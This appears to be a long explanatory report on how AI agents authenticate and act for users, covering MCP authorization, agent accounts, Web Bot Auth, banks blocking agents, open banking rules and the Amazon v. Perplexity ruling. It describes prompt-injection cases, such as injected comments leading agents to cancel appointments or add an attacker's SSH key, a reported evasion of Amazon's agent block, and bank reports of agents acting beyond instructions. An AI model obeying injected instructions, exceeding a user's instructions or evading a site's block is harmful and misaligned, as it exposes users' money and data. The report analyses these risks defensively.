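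The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to reach tools, has changed more in practice. The July 28, 2026 version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) discourages the dynamic registration that South criticized and keeps it only for older servers. An application can instead use a web address as its identifier, and the server fetches a description of the application from that address. Servers must also check that a token was issued for them and must not pass it on to anyone else. According to Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), the changes to authorization clarify established practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts.

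Authorization remains optional in the protocol, though, and the exchange it describes doesn't require a token to identify the agent separately from the application. A tool server also often has to contact another service, such as GitHub or Salesforce, to do what the agent asked. It needs a separate credential for that, and South found that developers mostly built their own arrangements. The final service may therefore record only the user or the tool server rather than the agent.

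In the United States, NIST is considering a project to demonstrate agent identity with commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed it in February 2026 in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By late 2026, NIST had released a summary of the comments and begun a series of blog posts, but the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as a possibility. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of the paper's "AI".)

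The project would concentrate on agents inside companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, so it may not do much for someone who wants help with a dentist appointment. A company can decide how its own agents identify themselves, but a public website has little control over the agents its visitors use. NIST acknowledges that consumer services are the harder problem, and says people will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is working on agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

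### A separate account

An agent can have its own account without any new standard, and the user can share with that account only what a task needs. South expects that companies will most likely use a similar arrangement in the near term. The agent would have a service account, which is an account for a program, with added details such as which model it runs on. Identity vendors already sell systems for managing these accounts, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, but the systems work together only to a limited extent.

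In late 2025, Microsoft previewed a version of this for Windows testers, in which agents ran under their own Windows accounts, in a separate session alongside the user's. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Agents could access the user's personal files in only six folders, including Documents and Downloads, and after a December revision they had to ask for permission first. The user could withdraw access in the settings or turn the feature off.

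Running the agent under its own Windows account separates it from the user's files and programs, but doesn't change the access that a login gives on a website. The agent's browser starts without the user's cookies. If the user signs in to Gmail there, the agent has the user's full Gmail session again.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent, launched in May 2025, had its own identity on GitHub. A developer could assign it an issue as they would to a colleague. At launch, the agent could write only to branches (working copies separate from the main code) that it had created. It could not approve or merge its own changes, and a firewall limited which internet addresses it could contact. GitHub listed Copilot as the author of each change and the developer who had asked for it as co-author, so the project's history identified both, as a delegated token does. Administrators could switch the agent off for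 particular projects.

If an injected instruction misled this agent, it could write bad code, but a person would have to accept that code before it reached the main branch. The agent would also have no access to the user's account settings, where the scripts in the CELLMATE test tried to add an attacker's SSH key. GitHub could design its agent this way because it also runs the website. An independent developer can use only the accounts and permissions that a site offers.

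A separate identity also helps when several people use one agent. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The officer may see everyone's salary, and the agent works with the officer's permissions, so it could reveal salaries to the whole channel. If Rᵢ is the set of documents that member i may read, the agent should use only documents in

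R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

which are the documents that every member may read. South knows of no standard way to enforce this. With a separate account, the company can come close by sharing only suitable documents with the agent, although somebody has to update the list when people join or leave the channel.

### Why few agents have their own accounts

Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% let them use shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. These figures cover all kinds of company agents, not just browsing agents. People who use a browsing agent at home are probably even less likely to give it a separate account, partly because of how websites work.

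Many sites don't let users share access with a second account. At the dental practice, a patient can sign in and manage appointments but can't invite another account to do so. An account in the agent's name wouldn't help, because the agent isn't a patient. Other errands don't require shared access. An agent could buy printer paper from its own account at a shop, with a prepaid card that limits its spending, although it wouldn't have the user's member discount or order history.

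Some sites also restrict how many accounts a person may have. Facebook's terms have long limited each person to one. GitHub's terms have allowed a person one free account and also a machine account, which a program can use. A user who opens a second account against a site's rules risks losing both.

Other sites check that a new user is a real person, for example with a phone number, an identity document or a face scan. An agent cannot honestly pass such a check unless the site makes an exception. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* discusses Australia's age limit for social media, where the checks may keep out agents as well as children. It suggests that platforms admit agents whose credentials link them to a verified person. Until sites do that, the user could take the check on the agent's behalf, but the site would then have two accounts registered to one person and no sign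 that an agent uses one of them.

Business software often costs a fixed amount per account. If a company pays $15 a month for each of its 50 employees and gives each of them an agent with its own account, the bill rises from $750 to $1,500. The company could avoid most of the increase by having everyone share one agent account, but that account would end up with the combined access of all 50 people.

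If Sᵢ is what employee i shares with the agent, the common account can reach

S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

An employee who cannot open a colleague's folder might get its contents by asking the agent. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, since the agent has permissions from several people and may use one person's permission for another person's request. An instruction injected into one employee's email could likewise make the agent open documents that someone else had shared with it.

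Even an agent with a single user tends to gain access over time. The user shares a folder for one task and has little reason to remove the agent afterwards, because everything works. After a year, the agent's account might have access to nearly as much as the user's own. NIST describes this accumulation as an old problem that agents will make worse. Tokens can accumulate permissions too. When an agent using the Model Context Protocol needs an additional scope, the specification advises it to request its earlier scopes again along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose them. This saves the user from repeated prompts, but a token that at first only allowed the agent to read files may later allow it to change them.

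Removing the agent takes more than ending its session. South distinguishes revocation, which cancels the agent's current credentials, from de-provisioning, which removes its identity and all the access that goes with it. If someone only revokes the credentials, folders shared with the agent's account stay shared, and anyone who later gets into that account can open them. A company can automate the removal across its own systems, but a person at home has to remember each service where they shared something.

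### Signed requests from agents

Web Bot Auth, another proposal at the IETF, lets an agent identify itself to any website, including one where it has no account. It relies on cryptographic signatures attached to HTTP requests. The exchange works roughly like this:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key for signing and publishes the matching public key on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each request. The signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, among other details.
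3. The site looks up the company's public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site knows which company's key signed the request and can decide how to treat it.

Websites now often try to recognize automated visitors by their network address or by the name their software sends. Any program can send another program's name, and a company's network addresses may change. A signature is much harder to fake. According to South, the web infrastructure companies Cloudflare and Vercel are working on the proposal with Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents.

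The main benefit for agents is that sites might stop blocking them. A shop that now turns away all automated visitors could admit agents from companies it trusts and refuse the rest. South worries that this could divide the web into two tiers, in which only recognized agents get access and anonymous ones do not. A small developer or a person running their own agent might then have trouble getting in.

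The proposal suits agents in hosted browsers better than those on a user's computer, because the company running a hosted browser can keep the private key on its own servers. If the company put the same key into software on millions of laptops, someone could probably extract it and use it to sign requests from any program. Each laptop would need its own key or would have to get each signature from the company's server.

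A valid signature also doesn't show what the user wanted. South explains that Web Bot Auth authenticates the company's agent platform, whereas a delegated token can show which user granted authority and for what. Suppose a patient asks a signed agent to check their dental practice's opening hours, but a comment on another page instructs it to cancel their appointment, and it does. The agent's software signs the cancellation request, and the browser attaches the patient's cookie. The practice can verify which company runs the agent and which patient is signed in, but not that the patient asked only about opening hours.

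The practice could still use the signature to apply its own rule, such as texting the patient for approval before letting any agent cancel an appointment. To know what this patient had allowed, it would also need something like a delegation token sent with the request. A bank has the same problem with more money at stake, and often cannot even tell that an agent is involved.

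## Personal agents logging in to bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October 22 article on the news site Axios, that large US banks had found third-party AI agents working in their customers' accounts. The customers had generally supplied the usernames and passwords themselves. Most banks require customers to log in personally, so the agents had the customer's permission but not the bank's.

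Mills's sources also described agents that contacted call centres or took actions that appeared to be independent of the user's instructions. These accounts are hard to interpret because a bank sees an agent's requests but not the user's instructions. Mills's sources said that many banks have this difficulty. One executive struggled to tell agents apart, or to tell an agent the customer had authorised from one that had broken in.

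The report doesn't name the banks that found agents or give the number of accounts or any losses. Morgan Stanley told Mills it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Reuters had not independently confirmed the story, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). It is easy to believe that customers share their passwords, and Mills says in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that this explains many of the cases, but the claim that agents exceed their instructions needs better evidence.

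### How the banks responded

Several banks had already acted by the time the story appeared. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes the policies of three of them, and Mills and EconoTimes add some details:

| Bank | Reported response |
|---|---|
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes |
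| Citi | Does not let third-party agents log in or carry out transactions, but lets customers share read-only data through certain providers |
| JPMorgan Chase | Keeps outside agents out until its own protective tools are ready, and has blocked some credential-sharing services that let agents move money |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun to block third-party agents |

Bank of America also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. It is working with agent providers so that customers can trace funds that an agent has moved. A Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone.

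A bank can only block the agents it recognizes, and an agent in the customer's own browser is much harder to recognize than one that runs in a hosted browser or signs its requests. Blocking may therefore push some customers towards running agents in their own browsers, which gives the agents the most access. Amazon's case against Perplexity depends on the legal question of whether a site may refuse an agent that its own customer has invited.

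Besides security, banks have a financial reason to keep agents out. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. The average US checking account pays 0.1% a year, and Apollo's chief economist warned that assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 in checking would earn about $10 a year at the average rate and $400 at 4%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold a combined $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

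A rule that lets agents read balances but not move money protects customers from misled agents, and it also helps banks keep deposits that customers might otherwise move to get a better rate. The security argument is still sound, but it would be more persuasive if the banks offered agents a safe way to make the transfers customers want. Some bank executives told Mills that they need to find a middle ground because customers will want to use agents.

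### How personal agents get a login

Meta launched its personal assistant Muse in September 2026. OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). If a site doesn't offer tokens, connecting an account there requires getting the agent past the login page.

An agent can do some tasks without a login. The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) quotes Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former security chief, who booked a rental car through an agent without giving it access to his Avis account. He advises users to "start narrow" and grant more access only as they come to trust the agent. But an agent can't tidy an inbox without access to all of it, or pay a bill without some way to pay.

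On the day of the Axios story, the password manager 1Password opened its service to personal agents, as Dent (2026), in *1Password will let you hand your data security over*, reported. A password manager stores a person's logins in an encrypted vault and fills them in on request. 1Password names Muse, Dots and Anthropic's Claude among the agents it integrates with. Its product page listed Muse and SpaceX's Grok Bot as rolling out within days, and offered a waiting list for other agents. A login goes like this:

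1. The agent reaches a site's login form and asks 1Password for the credential. It proves its own identity to 1Password with a unique digital key.
2. The user sees which login the agent wants and why, and approves or refuses. If several saved logins match, the user can choose one.
3. 1Password fills the password or one-time code straight into the form. The agent learns only that it has access.
4. Once the site accepts the login, 1Password removes the credential from the page so that the agent can't read or reuse it.

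Connecting an agent doesn't give it access to the rest of the user's password vault. How often the user must approve a login can vary by agent.

### What hiding the password protects

Hiding the bank password from the agent prevents several attacks. A model that never receives the password cannot type it into an attacker's page, even if an injected instruction misleads it. The password also stays out of the agent's conversation history, where a later task or a breach at the agent's developer might expose it. Many people reuse passwords, so preventing a leak of the bank password can also protect their other accounts, such as email.

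As with OpenAI's cloud browser, none of this limits what the agent does after it logs in. 1Password says in its FAQ that an agent may be able to see information and take actions in the account, depending on the agent and the website. It advises users to review the task and the account before they approve access.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to check whether a $120 electricity payment has gone through, and the agent meets an injected instruction along the way. Its reach depends on how it got into the bank account:

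| What the misled agent tries | It knows the password | 1Password filled in the password | It holds a read-only token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the password to an attacker | Possible | Not possible | Not possible |
| Copy recent transactions | Possible | Possible | Possible, if the token covers them |
| Transfer money | Possible, unless the bank asks for another check | Possible, unless the bank asks for another check | Not possible |
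| Log in again next month | Possible until the customer changes the password | Needs 1Password again | Can read until the token expires or someone revokes it |

The password manager makes almost no difference to the second and third attempts, which are the ones most likely to hurt the customer. It does help in some less obvious cases. Many sites ask for the current password before they let anyone change it, so an agent that doesn't know the password would have to go back to 1Password. The user would then get an unexpected request, which might alert them that something was wrong.

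The approval in step 2 resembles an OAuth consent screen, but with OAuth the bank lists the permissions and then refuses anything outside them. 1Password can refuse the login but cannot control the session that follows. The user also bases the decision partly on the reason shown for the request. If the agent supplies that reason, a misled agent may give a convincing one, much as the agents in Hossen's experiment passed on the attacker's advice in their reports.

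An agent's login looks ordinary to the bank because the password is correct, and so is the one-time code if the bank asks for one. Banks introduced these codes partly to confirm that the customer was present, but when an agent logs in, the customer may be present only long enough to tap "approve" on a phone. A bank that wants to keep agents out therefore has little reason to welcome a service that logs them in this way, even though it is safer than pasting a password into a chat.

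### How budgeting apps used to read accounts

Banks have dealt with shared passwords before. Budgeting apps need to know what their users spend, and for a long time they usually found out through screen scraping. As Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) explains, the customer gives a third party their online banking username and password. The third party logs in as the customer and extracts the data from the pages. It is often an aggregator, a company such as Plaid that connects many apps to many banks.

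A budgeting app that logs in with the user's bank password only needs to read transactions, but the password also lets it make transfers. Hardt's account of OAuth has a similar example, in which a printing service needs access to a user's photos.

The alternative is for the bank to offer an interface for programs and issue OAuth tokens to the apps. People call the whole practice open banking. US banks are moving customers' connections from scraping to these interfaces, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, but scraping is still widespread. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* reports that many institutions have made data-sharing agreements with Plaid and other aggregators, partly to end insecure ways of gathering data, while others have stalled.

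Switching from passwords to read-only tokens was relatively easy for budgeting apps because they only read account data. The switch removes permissions they never used, and their customers notice no difference. A personal agent that pays bills needs permission to make payments, which a read-only token doesn't give it. As long as banks offer agents only these tokens, customers who want their bills paid will have a reason to keep sharing their passwords.

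### Section 1033

In the United States, the legal basis for open banking is section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page *Personal Financial Data Rights*, the section requires banks and similar companies to give consumers their transaction data and other account information on request, subject to rules that the bureau writes.

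The bureau began work on those rules in 2016 and finished them in October 2024. They covered credit cards and Regulation E accounts, which include ordinary checking accounts. FinTech Global's *CFPB rethink leaves open banking compliance in limbo* (2026) lists some of the duties on banks. Banks could not charge consumers for access, had to provide data as accurate as that in their internal systems, and had to publish figures on uptime and performance. Uptime matters because an app's developer has a good excuse to go back to scraping if a bank's interface is often down.

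Third parties also had duties. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*, a customer's consent lasted at most a year, and the third party could use the data only as reasonably needed to provide the requested service. It needed separate consent to sell the data or use it for targeted advertising. These terms resemble a legal requirement of least privilege, although they depend partly on the third party complying once it has the data.

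Banks and banking groups immediately sued over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's open banking rules. Ballard Spahr's *Judge delays effective dates of CFPB’s open banking rule* explains that Judge Danny Reeves of a federal court in Kentucky delayed the compliance dates, the first of which would have been June 30, 2026. The court also barred the bureau from enforcing the rules, finding that the rules probably exceeded the bureau's authority. The rules are still on the books, and the order binds only the bureau. Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that state attorneys general might try to enforce them.

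The bureau is rewriting the rules. CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asked for comments on four issues, two of which bear directly on agents. One is who can serve as a consumer's "representative" when requesting data. A narrow definition might exclude companies that run AI agents, or at least leave them without a legal right to a token, but it would not stop their users from sharing passwords.

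The other question is whether banks may charge for access. By June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, the bureau reportedly planned to allow fees after a certain number of free requests. An assistant that checks a balance before each purchase could use up a free allowance quickly. If its developer then had to pay for every request but could log in with the customer's password for free, the fee would encourage the less safe method. Banks reply, correctly, that a secure interface costs money to run. A free allowance large enough for one household's normal use might satisfy both sides.

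Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported in August that the CFPB had sent a revised open banking proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. Its contents were not yet public. Most existing duties, including building interfaces for sharing data, seemed likely to remain in some form.

Two bills differ on how programs should get access to bank data. A New York bill, still in committee in June, would require banks to provide a free interface for programs, and would extend the right of access to all consumer financial products and to small businesses. Each violation could cost a bank up to $10,000. In Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act would protect screen scraping as a second route alongside the interfaces. Aggregators would have to disclose the risks of scraping and let customers opt out, but a bank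 could not refuse access for customers who had not opted out.

If the GUARD Act passed in that form, banks might have to allow some of the logins they now want to block. A company whose agent logs in to collect a customer's transactions looks a lot like an aggregator, but one whose agent logs in to pay a bill does not, because the Act concerns access to data. A bank that can't tell an agent from its customer would also struggle to tell whether the agent had logged in to collect data or to make a payment.

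### What moved the banks without an enforced rule

Many US banks built or joined data-sharing interfaces even though no regulator ever enforced the 2024 rule against them. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* describes a debate over whether demand or regulation should drive open banking. The US experience gives some support to relying on demand, but banks had expected a mandate for years, so it is hard to know what they would have done without one.

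Common technical standards helped aggregators move away from scraping, which would be just as attractive if they had to write separate software for thousands of banks. FinTech Global describes a market that is converging on an industry-standard interface. Contracts between banks, aggregators and apps settled many of the remaining questions, including who pays when something goes wrong, what insurance each party carries, who may audit whom, and what access costs.

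Large agent developers could sign contracts like these. Meta or OpenAI could accept liability for a defined set of errors, and a bank could then issue tokens to their agents and revoke the tokens if the losses grew. A person who runs an open-source agent at home has no company to sign for them. They might connect through an aggregator that has an agreement with the bank, as small budgeting apps do, but the aggregator would have to accept responsibility for software it doesn't control.

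Bank of America also gives liability as its reason for waiting. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access and never told the bank to stop that person. A customer who hands over a password may therefore have trouble getting the money back. It is much less clear how the rule applies when the customer gives the password to a program, or when a stranger's web page misleads that program. Albu reports that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorize such systems and who is liable for their mistakes. In the meantime, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions.

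### Reading an account and paying from it

US open banking mostly offers access to data, typically read-only. Mills reports that most banks have authorized such access for agents or are moving towards it, as they already have for budgeting programs like Quicken. Read-only access is close to ideal for an agent that answers questions about spending. A misled agent could not empty the account, though it could still leak the customer's transactions, which can reveal a medical condition or a home address.

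The 2024 rule also required banks to share the information that a third party needs to start a payment, although the payment itself goes through a separate system under separate rules. A program with read-only permission might therefore obtain details that someone could use to take money through that other system. Anyone who gives an agent a read-only token should check whether it covers those details, since an agent that only tracks spending doesn't need them.

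The EU's open banking law, the second Payment Services Directive of 2015, requires banks to let licensed firms read a customer's payment account, or start a payment from it, when the customer agrees. The firm must identify itself to the bank, so the bank knows the request did not come directly from the customer. With some exceptions, such as small sums, the customer's approval of an online payment must be tied to a specific amount and payee. If a payment was unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault.

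For "transfer $100 to Bob", this comes close to a Rich Authorization Request. If an injected instruction changed the payee to a stranger, the customer's approval for Bob would not cover the new payment. The agent would need the customer to approve the stranger's name too, though the customer might do so without reading it. The directive also already settles much of what Bank of America is still trying to work out.

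It was not written with agents in mind, though. A developer would need a licence or a licensed partner, which is a serious obstacle for a small project. An agent also can't pay twenty bills overnight if the customer has to approve most of them one at a time. The rules for licensed firms do little about an agent that logs in to the bank's website with the customer's password, although a second check on the customer's phone may interrupt it.

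A US bank could offer a similar division of work without waiting for a new law. The agent would have a token for reading balances and bills, and a second permission to prepare payments but not send them. The customer would open the bank's own app, see "$120 to the electricity company" and approve it there. This would satisfy Bank of America's wish for a person to approve money leaving the account, and the bank's records would show which payments an agent had prepared. Customers would lose some convenience, and banks would have to accept that agents might prepare transfers of customers' savings to competitors with better rates.

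## Amazon v. Perplexity and whose access it is

Like the banks, Amazon found outside agents working in customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. It sued Perplexity, which makes Comet, and the case became the first in which a US federal appeals court applied the main anti-hacking law to an AI agent. The judges had to decide whether the customer or the company that built the agent is the one entering a website when the agent uses the customer's session.

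### From the first objection to the failed rehearing

The dispute began with an agent that placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity was doing this in November 2024, according to Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer. Amazon objected that this broke the terms of its Prime service and made returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies reached an agreement.

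Comet, released in 2025, worked in customers' own accounts instead. Amazon noticed this in early August, asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself, and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Kaba says a new version of Comet got around the block within 24 hours. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed how the agent identified itself.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argued that a trespass is still unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

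On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to Search Engine Journal, the order barred Perplexity from using any AI agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and from creating accounts for agents. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order about a week later. The order therefore had little if any time to take effect.

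A three-judge panel vacated the injunction on August 4 in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On September 10, the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the lawsuit continued in the lower court.

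### Where the agent runs and whose cookie it sends

The panel took its clearest description of Comet from a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, divide Comet into three parts. The browser and the assistant run on the user's computer, and the AI models run on Perplexity's servers. A shopping task goes roughly like this:

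1. The user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

If the user has signed in, the browser attaches the user's session cookie in steps 2 and 5. McSherry and colleagues say that the password stays on the user's device and never goes to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers choose the clicks but never contact Amazon directly.

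Browsers also send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the agent was active, which would have let Amazon block the agent. According to Amazon, Comet instead sent the same string as Google Chrome.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post, points out that browsers commonly present themselves as other browsers in their user-agent strings. Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's string, and Brave often does something similar, because many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognize. Chrome's own string mentions Mozilla and Safari for much the same reason. This is a good defence of Perplexity's original choice of string, but a weaker one if Perplexity changed the string to get around a block, which is the point in dispute.

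### Why the panel said the user accesses Amazon

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorization or exceeded it, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The panel considered only the first requirement.

The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the panel took this to mean a person or a company. However advanced the assistant is, Smith wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity could still be liable, since a company can break into a computer with a tool, so the panel asked whether Perplexity had used the assistant to access Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or part of one. The panel decided that the user had entered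 Amazon's servers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity's receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering them.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and if Perplexity's access to Amazon violated it, Perplexity's users might be guilty of helping. The panel doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an assistant.

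Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. In a promotion, it had messages sent through Facebook to its users' friends, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable even though the users had agreed. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the rule as allowing a site to revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Chesney applied the same reasoning to Comet.

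The panel answered that the *Power Ventures* court had mostly analysed authorization and assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Smith acknowledged that the earlier opinion implied this access. The precedent therefore still stands. If a company itself enters a site, its users' consent may not be enough, but Perplexity had not done so.

Perplexity's preferred precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), didn't fit perfectly either. In that case, a lower court declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension, but the extension passively recorded data Facebook had already sent to the user, whereas Comet's assistant clicks and makes purchases.

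The panel's reasoning on the California law is less convincing. That law also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers arguably cause input to Amazon's whenever they determine the next click. The panel accepted that the definition might be broader, but said only that the user was still the person accessing Amazon or causing the access.

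### Amazon's case for control

Amazon argues that an agent in a customer's private account can expose the customer's data and money, and that Amazon can't manage this risk if it can't detect the agent. If researchers find a flaw in an agent, a shop that recognizes the agent can restrict it until its developer fixes the flaw. Kaba cites reports of attacks on Comet, including prompt injection. Some attacks could start in the shop itself. Educated Guesswork notes that a hostile seller could hide instructions in a product photo, and that the browser can do little about this because the agent has to read the page to shop.

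Amazon says that anyone who buys things on another person's behalf should be open about it. When agents identify themselves, shops and developers can also discuss problems before those problems harm customers.

Amazon says it has invested billions of dollars in the store and is entitled to set the rules there. Kaba complains that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and doesn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery. A shop can usually turn away a friend sent by a customer. At the appeal hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that Perplexity was more than a toolmaker because the shopping stops without a connection to its servers.

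The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity also said it had fixed any such problems. The ruling doesn't show that Comet is safe, however. Brave's demonstration, in which the agent read a login code from the user's Gmail, showed that Comet could be tricked into misusing a session at a site that wasn't at fault.

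Amazon's own terms also weaken its case for disclosure. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), they required agents to identify themselves and restricted them to the public parts of the site. An agent that followed both rules couldn't sign in to buy anything, so identifying itself brought little benefit.

### Perplexity's case for choice

Perplexity argues that people have the right to choose the software they use on the web. In a November 2025 post, quoted in Sneos' *Intelligent reply to Perplexity cofounder blog post* (2025), the company said Comet's assistant visits a site with "your credentials, your permissions, and your rights". It concluded that an assistant must be indistinguishable from its user and that companies have no right to discriminate against people because of the AI they use.

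This view has a long history among browser developers. People already use browsers to block advertisements, translate pages and read text aloud without asking each site's permission. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari filling in an address at checkout. McSherry and colleagues warn that if sites could use anti-hacking law to forbid tools, they could threaten the developers of password managers and screen readers. They add that companies have for decades used the law against comparison-shopping tools.

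Amazon's interests also differ from its customers'. Sellers pay Amazon to show their products high on the page, and an agent can ignore those placements and rank products by what the customer wants. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, so it would decide which competitors' agents to admit.

This is a strong argument for letting people choose an assistant, but it doesn't follow that the assistant should have all their permissions. Perplexity says in its post that the assistant can't do anything the user can't, but by the capability argument, the danger is that a misled assistant could misuse any of the user's permissions. If Amazon offered a permission for one purchase under $50, a customer could freely choose an agent and give it only that permission.

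A user's right to choose an assistant doesn't require hiding the assistant from sites. But sites can block an agent that identifies itself, so Perplexity's position would be stronger if it offered to identify its agent to any site that agreed not to block it.

### What the ruling leaves open

A ruling on a preliminary injunction is partly a prediction of who will win the case. The panel decided that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence so far, and that the other considerations didn't justify an injunction. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the panel did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had proved enough loss. Amazon could still bring better evidence about how much control Perplexity has over the assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes sites as facing agents that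 "no statute" lets them bar. That goes further than the ruling, which considered two laws and one product.

The panel also left open claims based on other kinds of law, which can matter a great deal. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in 2022, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that a court later found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ then accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

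The panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms may support a claim against customers better than one against Perplexity. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* says that the provisions on agents address people who use or deploy one. Suing its own customers would be an unattractive way for Amazon to enforce its rules, but it could close their accounts. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not responsible.

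The panel described an assistant that carries out its user's directions and didn't consider one that a stranger has misled. If a product photo made the agent buy something else, the request would still come from the user's computer with the user's cookie, but the user would not have directed the purchase.

### What the ruling encourages

Using the user's session now gives an agent's developer a legal advantage as well as a practical one. Perplexity could use a scoped token at Amazon only if Amazon offered one, and it would have to accept Amazon's conditions and stop if Amazon revoked the token. The user's session requires none of this and lets the agent do anything the customer can.

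Amazon has reasons not to offer a token either. An agent that ordered through an official interface might never show the customer a sponsored product. Educated Guesswork reports that Amazon has an interface for its affiliate programme, but that its terms forbid apps that imitate Amazon's shopping app.

The ruling does give Amazon one new reason to offer agents a token. While Amazon could hope to keep agents out with a court order, it had no need to give them limited access. If agents are going to arrive with full sessions anyway, Amazon might prefer an interface where it can recognize them and limit what they do. But developers would choose that interface over the session only if it were faster or more reliable. Amazon can also keep trying to block agents by technical means, which the ruling doesn't forbid. The customer would benefit most from a narrower permission but has no say in whether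 the two companies agree on one.

### Agents on the vendor's servers

The legal advantage may not extend to hosted browsers such as OpenAI's, where the vendor's computer contacts the site and sends the user's cookie. The panel relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never did this. Ropes & Gray say that an agent which communicates directly with a site's servers may get a different result. The table applies the panel's reasoning to four arrangements at a shop, though no court has yet ruled on the last three for AI agents:

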